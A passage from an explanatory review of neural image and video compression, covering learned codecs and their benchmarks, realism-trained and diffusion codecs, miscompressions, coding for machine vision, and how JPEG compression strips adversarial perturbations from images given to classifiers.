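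Loop filters gave the largest gains in the table. The multi-model filter uses several networks trained on different kinds of content, and another network selects one for each region. The decoder can make the same selection, so the encoder doesn't have to send it. Encoding took only 14% longer, but a clip that previously decoded in one second now took two and a half minutes, even with a graphics processor. For most video, it would be better to spend the extra time on encoding, because a company encodes a video once and many people decode it.

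These gains were also smaller against a better baseline. When the researchers switched on the adaptive loop filter, a conventional tool that adds only 23% to decoding time, the neural filter's saving fell to between 2.9% and 3.7%. The virtual reference frame saved 4.6% against HM but only 0.7% against JEM. The networks had evidently learned some of the same corrections that engineers had already designed by hand.

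Networks could also speed up encoding. An HEVC encoder tries many ways of dividing a frame into blocks. A small network that ruled out the unpromising ones cut intra encoding time by 61.1% but used 2.67% more bits, and the decoder needed no network.

The review ends its survey of video with the first fully neural schemes. DeepCoder used separate networks for prediction and for residuals, and VoxelCNN predicted each block from earlier frames and neighbouring blocks. Both performed about as well as H.264, the standard before HEVC.

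### The verdict in 2019

Ma and colleagues concluded that end-to-end neural image coding was "still in its infancy". In their summary, it outperformed only JPEG 2000 and struggled to match HEVC, while neural networks used within HEVC had clearly improved it. This conclusion was fair for most of the codecs they reviewed, but the best one, by Minnen and colleagues, had already outperformed HEVC's still-image coding, as the review itself reported.

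Ma and colleagues saw three advantages in neural networks. Networks learn from data instead of relying on hand-made rules, they can use information from distant parts of a picture, and they can represent both texture and meaning. The biggest obstacle was the computation and memory the networks required.

The third advantage led Ma and colleagues to call for codecs that preserve what a picture means as well as how it looks. Computer programs were analysing more and more of the world's pictures, but existing standards served only human viewers. In one of their designs, the encoder first compresses features for recognition and then uses them to help code the frame. They also suggested running recognition directly on the latent, since the encoders of neural codecs resemble recognition networks.

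### How neural image codecs overtook the standards

The next video standard, VVC (H.266), arrived in 2020 and compressed video more efficiently than its predecessor. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2021) report in *Advances In Video Compression System Using Deep Neural Network* that experts had studied neural filters extensively while developing it. The standards committee then issued a call for evidence on deep-learning methods that might outperform VVC.

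The convolutional family prevailed for still images. The table below shows a selection from the October 2026 review by Lu and colleagues. The table's fourth column gives the number of multiplications per pixel, in thousands.

| Codec | Year | Parameters (millions) | Multiplications per pixel (thousands) | BD-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised prior | 2017 | 7.0 | 204 | +67.80% |
| Scale hyperprior | 2018 | 11.8 | 209 | +30.14% |
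| Hyperprior with serial context | 2018 | 25.5 | 225 | +10.61% |
| ELIC | 2022 | 36.9 | 574 | −3.22% |
| TCM | 2023 | 76.6 | 1,824 | −10.70% |
| MambaIC | 2025 | 75.8 | 1,285 | −15.72% |
| HPCM | 2025 | 89.7 | 1,261 | −19.19% |
| DHIC | 2026 | 106.9 | 978 | −19.73% |

Lu and colleagues do not name the anchor beside these figures, but two entries show that it is version 22.0 of VTM, the reference software for VVC, in still-image mode. In Lu and colleagues' own tests, ELIC has the same result of −3.22% against VTM 22.0 on the Kodak photographs. *Learned Image Compression with Hierarchical Progressive Context Modeling* (2025) reports HPCM's −19.19% for Kodak, also against VTM 22.0. HPCM saved 18.37% on the professional photographs of the CLIC collection and 22.20% on Tecnick, so its lead does not depend on one set of pictures.

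On this reading, neural codecs passed VVC's still-image coding in about 2022. DHIC needs 52% fewer bits than the factorised codec (0.803/1.678 of its bitrate), but it has 15 times as many parameters and does almost five times as many multiplications. Decoding a 12-megapixel photograph takes about 12 trillion multiplications.

The comparison is only approximate. Lu and colleagues measured a BD-rate of +30.10% for BPG on Kodak. By their results, the hyperprior codec with serial context would use about 15% fewer bits than BPG, but Minnen and colleagues measured a saving of 8.4%. A difference of a few percentage points between two rows may therefore come from the test conditions.

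The gains came from better transforms as well as better entropy models. Around 2021, codec designers began to add attention, which lets a network relate distant parts of a picture. MambaIC uses a newer kind of network, a state-space model, for a similar purpose. But the two best codecs in the table are convolutional, with hierarchical context. TCM, which uses attention, needs the most computation of the eight but ranks only fourth.

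Among the other families, recurrent refinement has largely been replaced by codecs that offer several bitrates without repeated passes. Adversarial training became a term in the loss function of codecs designed for realism. Neither perceptrons nor random neural networks appear among the modern codecs that Lu and colleagues compare.

More recent work has also reduced the computation needed. Lu and colleagues built a family of small codecs called TinyLIC to measure how many extra bits each saving in computation requires. TinyLIC's BD-rate against VTM on Kodak is +14.78% with about 10,000 multiplications per pixel for decoding, +5.43% with 20,000, and −0.79% with 50,000. The largest version matches VVC's still-image coding with about a quarter of the computation that the 2018 hyperprior codec needed. It encodes and decodes more than 150 pictures of 1920×1080 pixels a second on an RTX 5090 graphics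 card. Lu and colleagues warn against comparing this with VTM's speed, because VTM is a tool for testing the standard and commercial VVC software runs much faster.

### From motion and residuals to conditional coding

Fully neural video codecs soon moved beyond DeepCoder and VoxelCNN. *DiffVC-RT* (2026) traces the current line of work back to DVC, a codec from 2019 that was the first to train the whole hybrid scheme from end to end. DVC keeps the steps of a conventional encoder and assigns each to a network:

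1. A motion network compares the new frame with the previous decoded frame and estimates how far each pixel has moved.
2. A neural codec compresses this motion information.
3. The encoder shifts the previous frame's pixels by the decoded motion, and another network cleans up the resulting prediction.
4. A second neural codec compresses the residual.

The decoder recovers the motion, makes the same prediction and adds the residual. The loss includes the bits for motion, the bits for the residual and the final error. Training can therefore produce rougher motion where this saves more bits than it adds to the residual.

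Subtraction is not always the best way to use a prediction, however. Imagine a warning light that switches between black and white in every frame. If the prediction is simply the previous frame, the residual is +255 half of the time and −255 the other half, which takes 1 bit to encode on its own. A codec that looks at the previous frame while coding the new one needs no bits, because black always follows white. In general, for a new frame x and a prediction x̃,

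H(x | x̃) = H(x − x̃ | x̃) ≤ H(x − x̃)

where H is the entropy, the smallest average number of bits that can describe a quantity. The equality holds because anyone who knows x̃ can turn x − x̃ into x and back. The inequality holds because extra knowledge never raises the average number of bits required.

The DCVC family, which began in 2021, therefore uses conditional coding. It gives the encoder, the decoder and the entropy model a context computed from earlier frames, and training determines how they use it, whereas a residual codec subtracts a prediction. The context can be any array of features, not just a picture, and can include features that carry information across many frames. The inequality guarantees only that an ideal conditional codec is at least as good as an ideal residual codec. Real networks may fall short of the ideal, but in practice the conditional codecs came to outperform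 the residual ones.

### Rate and speed in 2025 and 2026

In *Ultra-Fast Neural Video Compression*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared DCVC-UF, the latest member of the family, with its predecessors and with HM and VTM on six collections of test videos. All BD-rates below use VTM in low-delay mode as the anchor. Speeds are in frames per second at 1920×1080 pixels, with the neural codecs running on an RTX 4090 graphics card.

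| Codec | BD-rate | Encoding speed | Decoding speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Low delay* | | | |
| HM (HEVC) | +42.4% | 0.05 | 39.6 |
| VTM (VVC) | 0 | 0.01 | 23.6 |
| DCVC-DC (2023) | +14.5% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| DCVC-FM (2024) | −21.3% | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| DCVC-RT (2025) | −21.0% | 118.8 | 105.3 |
| DCVC-UF, low delay (2026) | −9.5% | 313.6 | 353.8 |
| *Longer delay* | | | |
| VTM (VVC) | −33.8% | 0.01 | about 23 |
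| DCVC-UF, small (2026) | −31.6% | 655.9 | 453.3 |
| DCVC-UF, large (2026) | −42.2% | 371.1 | 273.6 |

In low-delay mode, which video calls require, a codec predicts each frame only from earlier ones. When some delay is acceptable, as in film streaming, a conventional encoder can also predict from later frames. With this method, called hierarchical-B coding, VTM uses 33.8% fewer bits than in low-delay mode.

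Results vary widely between collections. DCVC-DC needs 14.5% more bits than VTM on average, almost entirely because of one collection, where it needs 90.2% more. On the other five, the average difference is close to zero.

Neural video codecs sped up most between 2024 and 2025. *Towards Practical Real-Time Neural Video Compression* (2025) introduced DCVC-RT, which compresses about as well as DCVC-FM but encodes 32 times as fast. It does about a seventh as many multiplications, which doesn't account for most of the speed-up. DCVC-RT also drops explicit motion, and with it a long chain of small operations. According to Li and colleagues, moving data in and out of memory and starting each operation take up much of the time in practice.

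DCVC-UF encodes eight frames together as one latent, using networks that combine information across the frames. Eight small decoders then rebuild one frame each in parallel, and a context passes to the next group. Li and colleagues added the changes to DCVC-RT one at a time. Grouping the frames raised the decoding speed from 105 to 349 frames per second but reduced the saving from 21.0% to 10.1%, because a single decoder worked poorly for eight different positions. Separate decoders raised the saving to 25.3%. A later change, training on sequences of 128 frames, raised it from 23.4% to 31.6% without affecting speed.

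Another change simplified entropy decoding. The encoder subtracts the predicted mean from each latent value before rounding it, so the decoder needs only the predicted standard deviation to read the rounded number from the bitstream, and can add the mean afterwards. DCVC-UF predicts all the standard deviations at once and reads the whole bitstream in one step, while earlier versions alternated four times between reading bits and running networks. This raised the decoding speed from 343 to 453 frames per second but reduced the saving by about two percentage points.

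The 42.2% saving overstates the lead over VVC because it comes from comparing a codec that waits for later frames with one that doesn't. Against VTM in hierarchical mode, the large model needs about 13% fewer bits on average. VTM still does better on two of the six collections, MCL-JCV and HEVC Class B. It also does better at very high quality, mostly above 40 dB, where Li and colleagues argue that viewers cannot see the difference. But VTM waits for up to 31 later frames, while DCVC-UF waits for only seven. When VTM also works in groups of eight, its saving falls from 33.8% to 23.7%. Li and colleagues did not test against ECM, the experimental software for VVC's successor.

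Other groups report similar progress. *Real-Time Neural Video Compression with Unified Intra and Inter Coding* (2025) gives an average saving of 35.7% against VTM while encoding at 65 frames per second and decoding at 46. Its codec recovers faster than competing codecs after a scene change, when earlier frames are of little use.

*BiECVC* (2025) presents the first neural codec to beat VTM's hierarchical mode on all the standard test collections, by 13.4% when VTM coded every 32nd frame independently and by 15.7% when it coded every 64th. Independently coded frames let a viewer jump to the middle of a film, but they take many bits. Li and colleagues found that VTM saves 19.8% by coding only the first frame independently instead of every 32nd. Changing this one setting can therefore matter more than choosing between two leading codecs.

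*Emerging Advances in Learned Video Compression* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the 2019 review, describes neural video codecs' compression as superior and treats system design and hardware as the challenges to investigate.

### One network per video

In a separate line of research, the encoder trains a new network for each video to produce the pixels at any given position in it. The encoder then compresses the network's weights and stores them as the file. The decoder only has to run this small network. *Enhanced Neural Video Representation Compression Across Extreme Complexity and Quality Scales* (2026) presents networks in four sizes, and the second largest beats both VTM and DCVC-RT. The method does best on long sequences, probably because the bits used for the weights are spread over more frames.

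In *Video Compression with Graph-inspired Neural Representation* (2026), such a codec saves 14.68% against VTM's hierarchical mode on the UVG collection but does worse than VTM on MCL-JCV, one of the two collections on which DCVC-UF also falls behind. The main drawback is slow encoding, which Li and colleagues put at around a thousandth of a frame per second, or more than three days for a 300-frame clip. That is too slow for a camera, though it might be tolerable for a film that millions will watch.

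Codecs that use one network for all videos have the opposite weakness. *Scalable Neural Video Representation Compression* (2026) points out that most still depend on large training collections and demanding decoders. DCVC-UF needs a graphics card, but not necessarily a new one. Its large model decodes 87 frames per second on an RTX 2080 Ti, a 2018 card.

### Why encoder and decoder must agree exactly

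Rounding causes the tiny differences in arithmetic that can make a decoder misread a bitstream. Computers store most fractions inexactly, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different processors, and even different versions of the same software, may add a network's values in different orders.

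An arithmetic coder represents the message as a number between 0 and 1 and divides that range among the possible values in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose the encoder assigns everything below 0.5000001 to the value 0 and the rest to the value 1, and sends a 0 by writing 0.50000005. If the decoder's network places the boundary at 0.5000000, the decoder reads a 1. It then uses this wrong value as context for the next probabilities, which garbles the rest of the picture.

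Such a coincidence is rare for any single value, but in the 2016 codec a photograph of 12 million pixels would have a latent of 6 million values. JPEG avoids the problem because its code tables are fixed or included in the file, so the decoder never has to calculate them.

Whole-number arithmetic gives the same result in any order, as long as no value overflows. Ballé, Johnston and Minnen showed in 2018 that neural codecs could use it. Lu and colleagues explain that a codec needs identical results only from the networks that compute probabilities in both the encoder and the decoder. They cite 2022 tests by Koyuncu and colleagues, who found that converting just those networks to whole numbers was enough for consistent entropy decoding in the still-image codecs they studied. In TinyLIC, this conversion increased the number of bits by about 0.5% on Kodak. Converting the entire codec to 8-bit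 whole numbers increased it by about 3%, but it also suits the low-power chips in phones.

Another remedy is for the encoder to add protective information to the file, which lets the decoder tolerate small deviations but makes the file larger.

In video, the frame or features that the decoder has just rebuilt become the context for the next frame, so a tiny difference in a reconstruction can affect the next set of probabilities. The two devices therefore have to agree on the reconstruction as well as the latent, or at least on everything that later frames use. Lu and colleagues regard efficient decoding with this guarantee as an open problem.

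### JPEG AI

The JPEG committee began work on JPEG AI in 2019, the year of the review by Ma and colleagues. JPEG AI is now an international standard for neural image coding (ISO/IEC 6048 and ITU-T T.840). It keeps the basic design of the convolutional codecs and codes brightness first, then colour, using the decoded brightness as context.

Decoders use from about 8,000 to more than 200,000 multiplications per pixel, and developers have demonstrated one of about 23,000 on mobile hardware. DHIC needs 978,000. Typical implementations run the entropy decoder on the main processor, where exact agreement is easier to ensure, and the large transforms on a graphics or neural processor. A decoder can rebuild one region of a picture without the rest, or show a rough version before the whole file has arrived.

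IEEE 1857.11, published in 2024, is another such standard besides JPEG AI. It defines three profiles for different amounts of computation. The most demanding one uses a learned transform modelled on wavelets, the technique behind JPEG 2000.

Neural codecs are difficult to standardise because they have improved by changing their networks almost every year, but a standard has to fix the decoder's behaviour so that people can still open an old photograph decades later. Lu and colleagues see no settled way yet to let the networks evolve without creating incompatible kinds of files. Researchers have begun to test JPEG AI on unfamiliar material and under adversarial perturbations.

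JPEG AI's designers also took up the 2019 call for coding that serves machines. They intended programs to work directly on the compressed representation, or latent, for example to classify a picture, remove noise or increase its resolution. A recogniser built this way would take the latent as input instead of the reconstructed pixels.

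## What changes when a codec is trained for realism or for machine vision?

Most of the codecs described so far minimise the bits used plus the error in the picture. A picture with a small error can still look unnatural, and a recogniser can still mislabel it. Codecs meant for human viewers or for recognisers therefore add another term to the loss.

### Why the smallest error looks blurred

At low bitrates, many different images produce the same bitstream, and the decoder must return one picture for all of them. If training penalises squared error, the best choice is the average of those images, as Agustsson, Minnen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Multi-Realism Image Compression with a Conditional Generator*. If the images show grass with the blades lying in different positions, their average is a smooth green patch that looks like none of them.

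Suppose a photograph contains fine black and white stripes. The bitstream records that there are stripes but not where they begin, so any given pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (255). A decoder that outputs mid-grey (127.5) everywhere has a squared error of 127.5², or about 16,256, at every pixel. A decoder that guesses where the stripes begin produces convincing stripes, but its squared error is zero half of the time and 255², or 65,025, the other half. Its average is about 32,513, twice that of the grey picture.

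The factor of two is general. Let b be the bitstream, and let the decoder draw x̂ at random from the images that could have produced b, each with its true probability. Then

E[(x − x̂)²] = 2 · E[(x − E[x|b])²]

because the original and the drawn image vary independently around the same average, by the same amount. Over many photographs, the drawn images have the same distribution as the originals, so their realism is perfect. This takes no extra bits and lowers the PSNR by 3 dB.

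### The rate-distortion-perception trade-off

Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, built a general theory around this conflict. They defined the lowest rate at which a codec can meet two limits at once:

R(D,P) = min I(X; X̂), subject to E[Δ(X,X̂)] ≤ D and d(p_X, p_X̂) ≤ P

I(X; X̂) is the mutual information, the number of bits that the reconstruction X̂ carries about the original X. Δ is the distortion between X and X̂. The divergence d measures how far the distribution of reconstructions is from that of originals, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. P = 0 therefore requires perfect realism, while P = ∞ gives the ordinary rate-distortion curve.

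Blau and Michaeli proved that relaxing either limit never raises the rate, and that under mild assumptions perfect realism costs extra bits or extra error over at least part of the curve. This holds for nearly every distortion measure, including MS-SSIM and distances between the features of a neural network, so a better distortion measure can't remove the conflict. They also proved that

R(D,0) ≤ R(D/2, ∞)

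for squared error. Perfect realism thus never requires more than a doubling of the error at the same rate, and often requires less.

The conflict between accuracy and realism is strongest at low bitrates. Blau and Michaeli give the example of a source that produces a 1 a tenth of the time and a 0 otherwise. With no bits at all, a decoder that always outputs 0 is wrong only 10% of the time, but its output is unrealistic because it never contains a 1. A decoder with perfect realism has to output a 1 a tenth of the time without knowing where, so it is wrong 18% of the time. With enough bits for an exact copy, both decoders are always right and the conflict disappears.

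Räber and colleagues write the corresponding training loss as

L = R + λD − β · realism, where realism = −d(p_X̂, p_X)

Perfect realism has the value 0, and anything less is negative. A larger β makes the codec's output look more natural but allows more error.

Realism in this sense is a property of a collection of pictures, not of a single picture. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, a 2026 survey, calls measuring perceptual quality without the original a longstanding challenge. Researchers usually estimate realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). They run originals and reconstructions through a network trained to classify images, fit a bell curve to the features of each group and measure the distance between the two curves. This takes thousands of samples, so papers on realism generally report FID on collections larger than the 24 Kodak photographs.

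### HiFiC

The best-known codec trained for realism is HiFiC, by Mentzer, Toderici and colleagues (2020), in *High-Fidelity Generative Image Compression*. It combines a hyperprior codec with a discriminator, and its loss is

L = λR + k₁ · MSE + k₂ · LPIPS − β · log S(x̂, ŷ)

Here λ multiplies the rate, and S is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the reconstruction x̂ is a real photograph. LPIPS measures the distance between two pictures using the features of a classification network, with the distance adjusted to match human judgements of similarity.

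The discriminator also receives the latent ŷ. Without it, a natural picture of something else could score well with the discriminator, and only the two distortion terms would penalise the mismatch. In tests, withholding the latent from the discriminator made the pictures less sharp. The distortion terms also stabilise training, which collapsed when Mentzer and colleagues removed them and let the encoder keep learning.

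Mentzer and colleagues then asked 14 people which of two reconstructions looked closer to the original, shown alongside. The participants made 4,876 comparisons on crops from 20 photographs and preferred HiFiC at 0.237 bits per pixel to BPG at 0.504. At 0.120 bits per pixel, HiFiC scored about as well as BPG at 0.390. HiFiC's PSNR was comparatively low, as the theory predicts. None of the six quality measures the researchers calculated would have predicted the participants' full ranking.

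HiFiC reconstructed small faces and very small text poorly, and the text looked as if it were set in another script. Mentzer and colleagues warned against using it for medical images or important documents.

### A dial for realism

HiFiC's designers fix the weight of realism during training. Agustsson and colleagues moved the choice to the receiver. In their codec, known as MRIC, β is an input to the decoder. Training draws a new β at random for each example and minimises

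L = λR + MSE/100 + β · (−log S + k · LPIPS)

so one decoder learns the whole range. At β = 0 it returns something close to the blurred average, and at β = 2.56, the highest setting they used after training, it adds sharp texture.

The pictures at the lowest and highest settings come from the same bitstream. In one example of 2,345 bytes, moving from the lowest to the highest setting made the picture much sharper but lowered the PSNR by 1.1 dB. This is a 29% increase in squared error, well below the theoretical maximum of 100%. On the CLIC photographs, the high setting matched or beat HiFiC on FID, and its PSNR was more than 1 dB higher than HiFiC's. The low setting matched VVC's still-image coding on PSNR.

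Agustsson and colleagues designed the dial partly to address the worry that viewers can't tell which details a realistic codec has added. A viewer who doubts a detail can decode the same file at β = 0. If the detail blurs, the decoder probably made it up, though the viewer still can't tell what was really there.

MRIC still needs a separate model for each bitrate. In *Controlling Rate, Distortion, and Realism*, Iwai, Miyazaki and Omachi (2024) added a quality level as a second control. Their codec, CRDR, has five trained quality levels, each with its own scaling factors inside the networks. Interpolating between these factors gave 17 bitrates from one model.

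A model that produces both high- and low-quality pictures is harder to train against a discriminator. For their model, CRDR, Iwai and colleagues got the best results with five separate discriminators, one per quality level, which they discarded after training. They also replaced an earlier loss that rewarded a reconstruction for looking more real than the original, and so penalised even good results heavily. CRDR's loss compares the reconstruction with the same picture at the next higher quality level, which is an easier target. In the team's tests, CRDR matched or beat HiFiC and MRIC.

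### Diffusion codecs

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To generate an image, it starts from random noise and removes a little at a time. A diffusion codec guides this process with information from the bitstream so that the result resembles the original. Many such codecs use large pretrained image generators, which have learned what things usually look like and can fill in detail that the bitstream leaves out.

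*CADC* (2026) describes several ways to guide the generator. PerCo sends coarse image features and a caption written by another network. ResULIC compares the meaning of the original with that of the reconstruction and sends the difference as text. A third method treats the rounding error in the latent as noise, which the diffusion model removes. *Lossy Image Compression with Foundation Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that viewers preferred its reconstructions to those of earlier generative codecs.

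The bitrates can be extremely low. *StableCodec* (2025) reports bitrates as low as 0.005 bits per pixel for its own codec and 0.003 for PerCo. At PerCo's rate, a 768×512-pixel photograph takes about 150 bytes. Early diffusion codecs decoded slowly because they needed many rounds of noise removal, but StableCodec and several others now need only one.

At such low bitrates, a codec can record that a picture shows a stone church on a hill, and roughly where the church is, but not how many windows it has, so the generator fills them in. *SDGIC* (2025) warns that below 0.05 bits per pixel, such codecs may produce natural-looking content that does not match the source. The pretrained generators in these codecs were built to create pictures rather than reproduce particular ones. *Preserve to Compress* (2026) attributes part of the problem to their latents, which have too few dimensions to preserve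 fine detail.

### What a codec makes up

In *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, Hofer and Böhme (2024) define a miscompression as an error that changes what a picture means, so that a person would describe the affected part differently after compression. They compressed three standard image collections with five neural codecs, inspected 552 reconstructions by eye and found miscompressions from all five codecs. The table shows examples from HiFiC and from CDC, a 2023 diffusion codec.

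| Codec | Bits per pixel | Original | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiFiC | 0.48 | A car with its brake lights on | The brake lights look off |
| HiFiC | 0.46 | The number 2264-7668 | The number 2254-7664 |
| HiFiC | 0.17 | People in a park | An empty park |
| HiFiC | 0.09 | An 8 on a camera lens | A 6 |
| CDC | 0.22 | Traffic lights with arrows | Round traffic lights |
| CDC | 0.08 | A church tower with a cross | A tower without one |

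The changed number was easy to read, and Google's text recognition software read the same wrong digits as people. JPEG at the same file size made the digits hard to read, so viewers had reason not to trust them. CDC tended to destroy text visibly, so it was less likely to mislead in this way. Hofer and Böhme also changed the random noise from which CDC starts, and the miscompressions persisted, so they were not just the result of an unlucky noise sample.

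Most miscompressions affected small details, and pictures of one large object against a plain background were less susceptible. The study was exploratory, so we can't tell from it how common these errors are, but it suggests that the danger depends on the task. Someone reading number plates needs the exact digits, while a classifier can probably recognise a dog without the exact position of each hair.

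### Coding for machines

A recogniser needs the evidence that distinguishes one label from another, whether or not the picture looks good. The simplest way to preserve that evidence is to add a recognition term to the loss:

L = R + λD + μT

T is the recogniser's loss on the reconstructed picture, and μ is its weight. During training, gradients pass from the recogniser back through the decoder to the encoder. If the recogniser detects vehicles, for example, the codec can learn to use fewer bits for leaves and more for the outlines of cars. However, the codec may adapt too closely to one recogniser and discard details that another would need.

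Training a codec for realism already does some of what training it for machine vision does. *Analysis of Neural Image Compression Networks for Machine-to-Machine Communication* (2022) tested HiFiC and other neural codecs on 500 street scenes photographed through a car's windscreen, with every road user outlined by hand. It notes that HiFiC's loss includes the distance between the original and compressed images, measured in the features of a neural network. A similar distance had already helped VVC compress pictures for Mask R-CNN, a network that finds and outlines objects.

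Another approach sends features instead of pixels. The camera runs the first layers of the recogniser, a codec compresses their output, and a server runs the remaining layers. The server doesn't have to reconstruct a picture, but only recognisers that share those first layers can use the features, and a person checking an alarm has no picture to look at. MPEG, one of the groups behind HEVC and VVC, has a project for each approach. Video Coding for Machines compresses pictures for recognisers, and Feature Coding for Machines compresses features.

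A recogniser can also work directly on the latent of an ordinary neural codec, as JPEG AI's designers intended. This saves computation by skipping the synthesis transform, and the file can still be decoded for a person to view. It also keeps the recogniser from seeing details that a realistic decoder would have added. But the recogniser must be trained for that particular codec, and retrained if the encoder changes.

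Coding for machines is less mature than coding for human viewers. In their review, Lu and colleagues write that its evaluation criteria and deployment requirements remain less standardised, and they list it among the field's longer-term directions. Most recognisers still receive pictures decoded by codecs designed for people.

### What compression costs a recogniser

Räber and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, while studying whether realism protects against attacks. They compressed and rebuilt unattacked images, then gave them to ResNet50, a convolutional classifier, and ViT, an attention-based one, both of which others had trained on ordinary photographs. The table shows the percentage of images each classifier labelled correctly.

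| Codec | ResNet50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Scale hyperprior | 78.7 | 80.4 |
| JPEG | 70.3 | 74.8 |
| ELIC | 60.0 | 68.2 |
| HiFiC | 61.5 | 70.8 |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.8 | – |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.1 | – |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0 | 52.2 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 68.8 |

In a separate experiment, Räber and colleagues measured 80.6% accuracy without compression. They do not name the classifier, but its accuracy after one round of JPEG was 71.5%, close to ResNet50's 70.3% in the table. If the classifier was ResNet50, its accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points with the hyperprior codec, 10 with JPEG, 21 with ELIC, and 35 or 19 with CRDR, depending on realism.

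These figures aren't a ranking of the codecs, because Räber and colleagues chose the settings to test defences and gave file size little weight in their comparison. ELIC compresses far better than the hyperprior codec at equal quality, so its lower accuracy here is probably due to a stronger compression setting.

The separate experiment also tested repeated compression. Accuracy was 71.5% after one round of JPEG, 70.0% after five and 69.9% after fifty. Further rounds at the same setting change little. A photograph that passes through several platforms may lose more, because each may resize it or use a different setting.

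CRDR's two realism settings allow a fairer comparison because β affects only the decoder, so both pictures at a given quality level come from the same bits. ResNet50 labelled 15.7 percentage points more of the realistic pictures correctly. With MRIC, the gain was 10.3 points. The decoder cannot add information about the original, so the realistic pictures must present the same information in a form the classifier can use better. ResNet50 was trained on sharp photographs, and blurred ones are unlike its training data.

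Realism may not account for all of the improvement, however. In both codecs, β also multiplies LPIPS, which measures the distance between two images in the features of a classification network. Raising β therefore trains the decoder to preserve features that classifiers use, as well as to produce natural-looking images. Räber and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

Compression can also reduce accuracy by much less. Räber and colleagues put CRDR, set to high quality and high realism, in front of 11 classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist adversarial perturbations. The classifiers' accuracy on unattacked images fell by only 1.4 to 2.7 points. The higher quality setting may explain the smaller drop, or these classifiers may depend less on fine detail.

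Retraining a classifier on compressed images should recover some of the lost accuracy, but Räber and colleagues did not try it. It could help the classifier handle unfamiliar blur and artefacts, but could not restore information the encoder has discarded. For CRDR at low realism, at least 15.7 of the 35 lost points should be recoverable in principle, because a different decoder recovered them from the same bits with the classifier unchanged. The other 19 could be due to missing information, remaining flaws in the realistic pictures, or both.

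## Why does compression remove adversarial perturbations?

Compression discards detail, which reduces a recogniser's accuracy somewhat on ordinary photographs. In an attacked photograph, the discarded detail includes the adversarial perturbation.

### How rounding erases a perturbation

If a DCT coefficient is 35 and the quantisation step is 16, the encoder divides to get 2.19, rounds it and stores 2. The decoder then returns 2 × 16 = 32. If an adversarial perturbation raises the coefficient to 38, the encoder gets 2.38 and still stores 2, so the decoder returns 32 again. Rounding has permanently removed the perturbation. The decoded value is 3 below the original 35, as it would have been without the attack.

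With a quantisation step of 16, every coefficient between 24 and 40 decodes to 32. A perturbation disappears if the coefficient stays within that interval, but a coefficient that starts near one end may cross into the next. Most of a photograph's coefficients are close to zero, which is the middle of an interval, so a small perturbation is unlikely to move them out of it.

The attacker's budget limits how far a DCT coefficient can move. *Feature Distillation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) shows that if no pixel in an 8×8 block changes by more than ε, no coefficient changes by more than 8ε. A budget of 4/255 lets each pixel change by up to 4 on the 0–255 scale, so the limit is 32. Brightening all 64 pixels by 4 raises the DC coefficient by 32 and leaves the others unchanged. The DCT preserves the sum of squares, so a perturbation that changes every pixel by 4 but is spread evenly over the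 64 wave patterns moves each coefficient by only 4.

In the JPEG block from the first section, the coefficient for the finest texture started close to zero and had a step of 99. The encoder would store it as 0 unless it passed 49.5, and a budget of 4/255 can't move it that far. The smallest step in that table is 10, so a shift of 4 in any coefficient that started close to zero would also be rounded to 0.

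If the perturbation leaves every coefficient within its interval, then C(x + δ) = C(x), so the bitstreams are identical and the recogniser gives the same output for both compressed pictures. This rarely happens, because a picture has tens of thousands of coefficients. But removing most of the perturbation may be enough to stop the attack, which relies on many small changes adding up.

A neural codec rounds its latent in steps of 1, so a latent value of 2.2 that the attack raises to 2.4 still becomes 2. A small perturbation δ changes the latent by roughly Jδ, where J is the matrix of the encoder's derivatives. JPEG's transform preserves the overall size of δ, so the limit of 8ε always holds. A trained encoder may shrink some changes and magnify others, so the same limit is not guaranteed. A single latent value that rounds differently can also alter an area of the reconstruction larger than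 JPEG's 8×8 block.

### The first experiments

In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) attacked OverFeat, a convolutional classifier, on the ImageNet validation photographs. They computed FGSM perturbations against the network alone, then compressed the perturbed images with JPEG at quality 75. OverFeat labelled 58% of the clean images correctly. With ε = 1/255, the attack reduced this to 23%, and JPEG raised it to 48%. With ε = 5/255, JPEG raised accuracy from 11% to 26%, and with ε = 10/255 only from 9% to 17%.

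The step sizes explain this pattern. In most software, quality 75 halves the entries of the usual table, so the steps for brightness run from 5 to about 60. FGSM changes every pixel by the full ε, so the typical shift in a coefficient is also about ε. A shift of 1 is less than half the smallest step, but a shift of 10 is more than half the step for many of the coarser patterns. Dziugaite and colleagues concluded that JPEG alone was far from a solution, because even their largest perturbations were barely visible to an untrained eye.

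In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) tested JPEG qualities from 100 down to 20 in steps of ten. They attacked images from CIFAR-10 and a German traffic sign dataset with FGSM and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Stronger compression removed more of the attack up to a point, after which errors increased again because JPEG's own artefacts made the network misclassify images.

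Their remedy was to retrain the network on compressed images, which they called vaccination. They trained nine networks, one for each compression quality, and each network classified the image at all nine qualities, giving 81 votes. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble raised accuracy from 29.0% to 79.6% under FGSM with ε = 0.02 (about 5/255), and from 27.4% to 82.7% under DeepFool. On traffic signs, the increase was from 41.0% to 73.4% under a much larger FGSM perturbation of ε = 0.08. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly on both datasets.

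Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, compared JPEG with four other ways of altering an image before a ResNet-50 classifies it:

- cropping and rescaling, with the predictions averaged over 30 random crops
- reducing each colour value to 3 bits
- total variance minimisation, which keeps a random selection of pixels and fills in the smoothest image consistent with them
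- image quilting, which rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs

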